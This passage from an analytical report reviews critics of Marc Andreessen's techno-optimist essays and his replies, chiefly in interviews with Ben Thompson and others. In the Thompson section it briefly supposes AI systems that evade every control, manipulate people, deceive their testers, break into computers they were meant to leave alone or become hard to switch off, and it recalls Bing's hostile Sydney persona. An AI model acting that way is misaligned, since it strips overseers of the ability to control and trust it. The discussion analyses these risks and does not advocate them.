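Karpf noted that many of the supposed enemies are technology workers. He argued that people in trust and safety aren't against technology and spend their time on practical questions about how a product works and who might misuse it. One of his readers, who had worked in chemical manufacturing, recalled the new American safety rules that followed the gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The reader and many colleagues first thought the rules would make their work almost impossible, but over time, the reader said, the rules made them better engineers.

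That is only one person's experience, and the nuclear industry is a counterexample, since even Klein and Yglesias think its rules became too heavy. Together, the two cases suggest that safety rules can help or harm an industry depending on how well they are designed, and neither case supports listing safety itself as an enemy.

Smith makes a similar point about sustainability. He imagines a small band of people who live on fruit and learn to cook and eat the seeds. They eat better until the trees die out. They could go back to throwing the seeds away, but learning to plant some would be better. Smith concludes that sustainability is one of the goals of technology, and suspects that Andreessen was really thinking of people who use the word as a cover for degrowth.

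### Power and democracy

Adrienne LaFrance, the executive editor of The Atlantic, made the most serious political charge. In *The Despots of Silicon Valley* (2024), she used the manifesto as evidence of an ideology she calls authoritarian technocracy. She says its followers think they should build whatever they can and that nobody should limit their power, and that they impose the results on a public they have neither consulted nor properly informed.

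One of LaFrance's examples is a 2012 experiment in which Facebook changed some users' feeds, without telling them, to see how it affected their emotions. Andreessen was on the company's board at the time. She finds it ironic that he attacks professors as unelected, unaccountable social engineers, because she thinks the description fits him and his colleagues better.

The word "authoritarian" doesn't fit what Andreessen says he believes. He lists authoritarianism among his enemies and writes that "technologically strong liberal democracies safeguard liberty and peace". Drezner, a political scientist, quoted the paragraph containing that line in *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"* and found nothing objectionable in it. LaFrance also went too far in saying that Andreessen considers every restraint on technology despicable, since in June he was willing to let governments ban new misuses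 of AI.

LaFrance's argument about practice is harder to answer, because a person can support elections and still run a company that makes decisions for billions of people who have no say in them. She used to be closer to Andreessen's view of regulation, and she still worries that governments will do harm when they regulate the internet. She changed her mind because she decided the leaders of these companies would not act in the public interest unless forced to.

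Smith, by contrast, thinks that inventors give power to society, which then decides how to use each technology. His example is networked cameras, which Americans use largely for fun and the Chinese government uses to watch its people. But this supports Andreessen's case only if society has some way to decide. Smith credits labour laws, consumer protection and environmental rules with making earlier technologies tolerable, and these are the kind of regulation that Andreessen distrusts.

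According to Jacobin's *Marc Andreessen’s Manifesto for Rule by the Few* (2025), Andreessen has since repeatedly cited the "Iron Law of Oligarchy", a theory by the sociologist Robert Michels that a small elite ends up running every organisation, however democratic it is meant to be. In Jacobin's view, he uses the theory as an excuse to dismiss democratic oversight of technology. Even if Michels was right, oversight wouldn't necessarily be useless, because only some elites have to face voters and courts.

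Klein called the manifesto "reactionary futurism" because it combines a gloomy view of modern society with a dazzling view of the future. He thought Andreessen was longing for brave, aggressive and strong people as much as for new technology. Klein granted that the left undervalues individual achievement. His main objection was practical. He called trust "the most essential technology of all" and argued that if technologists treat much of society with contempt, people will turn against growth and progress will slow down.

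Spiers later argued in *The Anti-Intellectualism of Silicon Valley Elites* that technology billionaires think their genius frees them from any obligation to everyone else. This doesn't quite match the manifesto, in which Andreessen accepts a welfare system funded by profits.

### The Marinetti dispute

Critics also objected to a passage that Andreessen adapted from Marinetti, which calls for technology to be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". Ten years after writing the original, Marinetti co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto. Vice's headline said that a technology investor had called an architect of fascism a saint. Karpf described Marinetti and Nick Land, the source of the phrase "techno-capital machine", as anti-democratic fascists whom Andreessen saw as fellow travellers.

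The borrowing was plainly deliberate, because Andreessen also listed Marinetti among his patron saints and told readers to study their work. His choice shows he admires the Futurists' love of speed and struggle and wasn't put off by what Marinetti did afterwards. Readers could fairly ask him to explain this. Even a sympathetic writer in PRINT, who had reposted the manifesto, considered objecting to Marinetti's inclusion, because the Futurists had called for war for its own sake and the destruction of museums.

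But the borrowing doesn't show that Andreessen is a fascist. He left out Marinetti's praise of war and his call to destroy museums, and the lines he kept attack the unknown, not any group of people. Marinetti shares the list with Hayek and Milton Friedman, who spent their careers opposing state control of the economy, so nobody could hold the politics of everyone on it. Andreessen also uses Land's phrase differently, since Land expected the machine to escape human control and Andreessen says it works for us.

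LaFrance was more careful than Vice. She wrote that the manifesto "is not a fascist document, but it is an extremist one", and that Futurism didn't have to end in fascism. She mentioned the history to show how an aggrieved movement that rejects the past can become political. But the comparison is of limited use for understanding Silicon Valley without evidence of what people there want politically. The figures she gives are weak evidence, since Donald Trump's share of the vote there rose only from 20% in 2016 to 23% in 2020.

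### A creed for the religion of progress

Fortune (2023) counted 113 uses of "We believe" in the manifesto on the day it came out. Farrell cited that count in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023) and called the text an apostolic credo. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay for The Economist, he compared the manifesto to the Nicene Creed, the statement of faith that many Christians recite in church.

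Farrell compared techno-optimism to the religion of progress that the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon proposed two centuries ago, with Isaac Newton as its chief saint and a council of 21 people to direct the sciences. Hayek later mocked it as the "religion of the engineers", but Andreessen's manifesto lists Hayek among its own saints. Farrell argued in *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right* that the new believers worship markets and AI, whereas Saint-Simon's followers worshipped the state.

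Counting phrases can show what kind of text the manifesto is, but not whether it is wrong. The statistician Nate Silver examined its beliefs one at a time, counting about 108 statements and agreeing with 84% of them. Farrell also called the people who fear AI a cult, as Andreessen had in June, and it is no better an argument coming from Farrell. His more useful complaint was that the quarrel between the two camps leaves little attention for practical questions about who controls AI and who benefits.

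The blogger Kevin Drum defended the religion of progress in *Progress is good*, though he admitted that he hadn't read the manifesto and didn't want to. He pointed out that faith in progress is two or three centuries old and that the world's prosperity depends on new technology. He suspected that critics mostly disliked Andreessen's triumphant tone.

Drum had quoted a better argument of Farrell's without answering it. Farrell wrote that this faith teaches investors that profits and progress always go together. Andreessen thinks they do because people make a voluntary sale only if both sides gain. But a sale can also hurt people who take no part in it, as when a factory pollutes a river. Economists call such harms externalities, and this objection doesn't depend on whether techno-optimism is a religion.

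Andreessen's belief that more technology can solve every material problem works like an article of faith. If a technology fails to solve a problem, or creates a new one, he can always say the solution is still to come, so no failure could count as evidence against his belief.

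## Did Andreessen answer his critics?

Andreessen has often discussed his two essays since publishing them, mostly in interviews, but he has rarely addressed a particular critic's argument. More often he has defended his general view when a host raised the usual objections, and he cut off at least one critic altogether. He also argues on X (formerly Twitter), where it is hard to search everything a person has posted, so he may have answered some critics there in replies that this report doesn't include.

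### The questions Ben Thompson pushed

Andreessen gave his fullest answers on extinction in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, a few weeks after the June essay. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter, told readers that he generally agreed with Andreessen and that they might find his questioning unsatisfactory, but he raised most of the safety writers' points.

Thompson said chimps might once have thought humans harmless, but "now they're stuck in zoos or whatever it might be." He asked why the arrival of AI should be different. Andreessen repeated his June argument that AI, unlike living things, did not evolve to fight.

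That is a decent answer to the fear that AI will want to dominate us, but a weak one to the point about chimps. People cut down the chimps' forests because they wanted timber and farmland, not because they wanted to conquer chimps.

Thompson then asked, "What about the accidental bad things, the so-called paperclip problem?" Andreessen replied that the story contradicts itself, because the AI has to be a genius that can evade every control, make its own chips and manipulate people, but also "so stupid that all it wants to do is make paperclips". This is the closest he came to answering Janz's argument, though he didn't mention Janz.

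Andreessen was attacking what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at achieving a goal, whether or not the goal is worth achieving. A fraudster, for example, can be brilliant at fraud. So there is no contradiction in the story of a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make paperclips. Andreessen could still be right in practice if systems that learn from human writing pick up sensible values along with their abilities, but he would need evidence about how training works.

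His answer also fits badly with the June essay, where he wrote that AI has no goals. In the interview, he said a clever enough AI would realise that paperclips are not "the only thing that matters in all of existence". To stop making paperclips for that reason, an AI would have to judge its goals and reject bad ones, which a tool that wants nothing could not do.

Thompson raised a related problem when he asked whether Andreessen's own view was "an orthogonal argument", since it also separates great intelligence from any drive to use it. Andreessen compared orthogonality to the Marxist theory of false consciousness and moved on to morality. He said the doomers expect an AI that can't reason morally, and that anyone could disprove this by having a moral argument with a chatbot. But the AI in the paperclip story could reason morally and still not act on that reasoning, just as people can do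 well in an ethics exam and still steal.

Thompson also suggested three possible reasons for Andreessen's position: extinction risk might not exist, AI might be inevitable anyway, or politics might be unable to find a reasonable middle path, as with Covid. Andreessen didn't adopt the last, which is close to Mowshowitz's theory about the dial of progress. He said he looked at AI as an engineer, and that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* contained no engineering and no testable hypothesis. When Thompson later summed up his view as "these people are just wrong", Andreessen agreed. This is some evidence that he believes what he wrote, though someone using bad arguments for strategic reasons probably wouldn't admit it to an interviewer.

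### What would change his mind?

In his June essay, Andreessen had demanded a testable hypothesis from people who fear AI will cause human extinction, and Thompson asked him for his own. Andreessen answered with a question about existing systems: "Are they seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth?" Thompson brought up Sydney, the strange and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had adopted in conversations early in 2023. Andreessen replied with an internet joke in which a monster can't understand why a human isn't afraid of it, and the human tells it to write an email.

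Later Thompson asked, "Is there anything that could happen to change your mind?" Andreessen said there was. He would worry if an AI woke up one day and began doing "incredibly devious things that it has decided to do". His examples were an AI that built its own chip plants, developed its own fusion generator or hired a hitman to kill him.

Andreessen deserves some credit for saying what would falsify his beliefs, since he had complained that the doomers' beliefs were unfalsifiable. But his warning signs come very late, because an AI that could run a chip plant and pay for a murder might already be difficult to switch off. He said nothing about the cases in between, such as an AI that deceives the people testing it or breaks into a computer it was supposed to leave alone.

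Andreessen proposed building the technology, testing it, finding the risks and then finding ways to contain them. Safety researchers, including some he had described in June as "paid to be doomers", do much of this work. They disagree with him mainly about whether the testing can keep up with the building.

### Experts, utopia and China

Janz had relied partly on the authority of people who helped to invent AI and warn about it. Andreessen told Thompson that inventors are poor judges of what their inventions will do to society, and gave the example of nuclear physicists who campaigned against nuclear power. That October he made the same point with Thomas Edison, who thought people would use the phonograph to listen to sermons at home, when most of them wanted music.

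The Edison story is a good reason not to defer to inventors, but it also shows that predictions about new technology are unreliable in general, which is a reason to doubt confident reassurance too. When Thompson asked whether people might say the same about Andreessen, who is best known for a web browser, and whether he worried about being wrong, Andreessen said, "Oh yeah, for sure".

Andreessen then said he held what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the constrained vision, whose adherents distrust sweeping promises of both heaven and hell and prefer to go one step at a time. Thompson objected that Andreessen seemed unconstrained about the benefits of AI. The objection was fair, since Andreessen had just said that AI might be the most important advance since fire. Andreessen answered that he expected the benefits to arrive gradually, and borrowed the title of a book by the economist Brad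 DeLong, *Slouching Towards Utopia*. This is more modest than the "material utopia" of the June essay, though he didn't retract that phrase.

Thompson asked whether Andreessen's support for open source AI, which anyone can copy, conflicted with his wish to beat the Chinese Communist Party. Andreessen said it made no difference, because Chinese spies had penetrated the American AI companies so thoroughly that China was getting "nightly updates of everything anyway". He would accept limits on selling advanced chips to China if they worked, but he doubted they would hold for long.

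If Andreessen is right about the spies, open source gives away little that China doesn't already have. But that would weaken his case for racing, because America can't build much of a technical lead if China gets every advance by the next morning. He could reply that what matters is whose AI the rest of the world uses. That would be a race to sell AI abroad, which wouldn't obviously require American companies to develop more powerful systems as fast as possible.

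### Other interviewers

Andreessen also debated Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and podcaster who had been warning since 2016 that people could lose control of superintelligent AI. In *Debating the Future of AI* (Harris, 2023), the two talked for two hours about subjects including the significance of evolution, the alignment problem, AI in war and economic inequality. The safety writers had most wanted Andreessen to answer them on the first two.

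Less than two weeks later, he discussed the June essay with the economist Russ Roberts on EconTalk. In *Marc Andreessen on Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argued that people who fear AI will destroy humanity are wildly overreacting. The podcaster Jordan Harbinger also raised the possibility with him that AI could become clever enough to wipe out humanity. Andreessen has heard the main objection many times, but from hosts, and he has answered it as a general worry without addressing any particular critic's version.

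### The podcast with Ben Horowitz

Five days after the manifesto appeared, Andreessen and his a16z co-founder, Ben Horowitz, discussed it at length in the episode *Why It’s Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (2023). They answered questions that listeners had sent in on X. The firm reissued the episode on 1 January 2026, and StationLM's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2026) gives a transcript.

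Andreessen and Horowitz first responded to a TechCrunch article that had asked when Andreessen last spoke to a poor person. Horowitz said that Andreessen had grown up with little money in a tiny Wisconsin town, while the article's writers had gone to expensive schools. Andreessen called the article an example of "luxury beliefs", the writer Rob Henderson's term for opinions that rich people can hold because others will suffer the consequences. He added that free markets had been lifting people out of poverty for 500 years.

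This is one of the few times Andreessen answered a specific criticism, and only the last part of his answer is an argument. His poor childhood and the writers' schools don't show whose policies would help or hurt poor people. Later in the same episode, he complained that critics had attacked him more than his ideas.

A few of the listeners' questions were sceptical, but none was openly hostile, and nobody asked about extinction, Marinetti, the list of enemies or what Andreessen stood to gain. One listener wrote that, Bell Labs aside, they had yet to see "systemic technological progress from private investment". Andreessen defended company laboratories, pointing out that the breakthrough behind modern AI came from Google. But he also called the government's research spending through the National Science Foundation "an outstanding investment", and accepted that private companies might not have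 done much of that research. Klein, Karpf and Smith all criticised him for overlooking what governments contribute, and here he conceded much of their point without mentioning them.

Another listener asked how markets would prevent monopolies. Horowitz answered that big companies become slow, as Google did when OpenAI beat it with technology that Google had largely invented. Andreessen said that supporting markets is different from supporting business. He said that a few large companies dominate most American industries, and that their lobbyists often write the rules that keep competitors out.

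Many of his critics would agree with that description but disagree with him about the solution. It also weakens his forecasts of higher wages and cheaper goods, which assume that companies compete. If most American industries are closer to cartels than to free markets, workers and consumers can't count on either until somebody breaks up the cartels.

Towards the end, Andreessen said that he would like "a better class of critic" and more carefully considered replies. He said there had been a few, but didn't say whose. Janz and Mowshowitz had written careful replies to the June essay months before. Horowitz thought that some of the more thoughtful critics had misread the manifesto as a demand to let technology run wild, when its question was only whether society would keep doing new things and fix problems as they arose. That reading is much milder than the manifesto's claim that holding back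 a life-saving AI is murder.

Andreessen did praise one objection, made on Twitter. The manifesto borrowed the economist David Friedman's idea that people do things for others out of love, for money or because of force. Andreessen had concluded that "love doesn't scale" beyond family and friends, so a large society has to choose between money and force. The critic replied that many inventors and artists work partly out of love for other people. Andreessen called this a really smart point. He and Horowitz agreed that his view of human nature had been too narrow, but added that an inventor who needs staff still has to pay them.

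### The blocking of Dwarkesh Patel

Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in March 2024 that Andreessen had blocked Patel on Twitter after Patel criticised him. Patel's essay is a reply to "Why AI Will Save the World", although Wikipedia says that he had criticised the manifesto. Patel also agreed with Andreessen about several things, so he was much closer to being a good critic than the people who called Andreessen a fascist.

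Still, one block shows very little, because Andreessen had been blocking people freely for years. He had once blocked Thompson, and unblocked him when Thompson emailed him. When Thompson asked, "Why do you block people who disagree?", Andreessen said that he used Twitter to find new ideas, followed about 22,000 people, and would follow or block anyone because of a single tweet. He also said he would unblock anyone who asked. We can infer from the block that Andreessen didn't want to read Patel's tweets at the time, but not whether he had read the essay or had an answer to it.

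### What he maintains now

Ten days after the June essay, Andreessen and Casado, partners at the same firm, defended it in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). a16z also reissued that episode in January 2026, with a new introduction that still described fears of existential catastrophe as misplaced. The choice of these two episodes suggests that Andreessen had not changed his mind, though a16z may have reissued them just to fill its schedule.

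His later interviews are consistent with this. In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), he still held that AI is best understood as code, and he compared the worry about it to the old debates over nuclear power. In March 2026 he returned to the lump of labour fallacy in a thread on X. That June, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he attributed many common fears about technology to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity, and he expected AI to expand what people can do rather than replace them.

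Andreessen's public role has changed more than his opinions have. He now sits on the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)*, an interview with him by CSIS, a Washington policy institute. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The interviewers wanted to move past whether AI would transform the world and ask who would bear the burden and whether institutions could absorb the disruption. Economists and journalists had been asking him much the same questions since 2023.

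Andreessen doesn't appear to have withdrawn any of the main claims in either essay. He has conceded some points about love as a motive and about publicly funded research, and he talks about utopia more cautiously than he did in June 2023. These changes don't affect his case against extinction risk, which still depends on the claim that AI is code that people build and control.
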